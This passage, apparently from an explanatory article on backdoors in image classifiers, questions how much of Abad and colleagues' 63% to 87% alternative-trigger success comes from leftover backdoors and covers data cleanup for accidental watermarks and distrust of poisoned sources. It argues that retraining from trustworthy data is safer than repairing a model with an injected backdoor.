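The low success of the original triggers clearly doesn't show that the repaired models are safe. But the alternatives may not use what is left of the backdoor, because Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every picture, and ordinary clean networks are also vulnerable to such changes. They tested the original triggers on clean models but did not report searching for alternatives on those models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. A single alternative pattern that worked on most pictures would be better evidence, but they leave this to future work.

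The same caution applies to accidental marks. An owner who has repaired a network to ignore one carton watermark should also test it on watermarks with other wording, scripts and positions, since the repair may work only for the version used to make it.

### When the cause still matters

The main task with an accidental artifact is to improve the data. The owner of a carton classifier could collect pictures of boxes from other sources, add the writing to pictures in other classes, and test the new model on pictures with and without the writing. The same sellers may also have supplied pictures of monitors and brooms, so the owner should check those for the writing too.

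An attacker who planted one trigger may have planted others, so the owner has reason to distrust everything else from the same source, including correctly labeled pictures with no visible mark, and any other models trained on that data. If the source supplied a finished model, the owner may not be able to check its training data. Liu and colleagues accept that people can use models with natural triggers if they take precautions, but say that nobody should use a model with an injected backdoor. Retraining from data with a trustworthy history is safer than repairing such a model, because a repair aimed at one trigger may not remove others that nobody has found.
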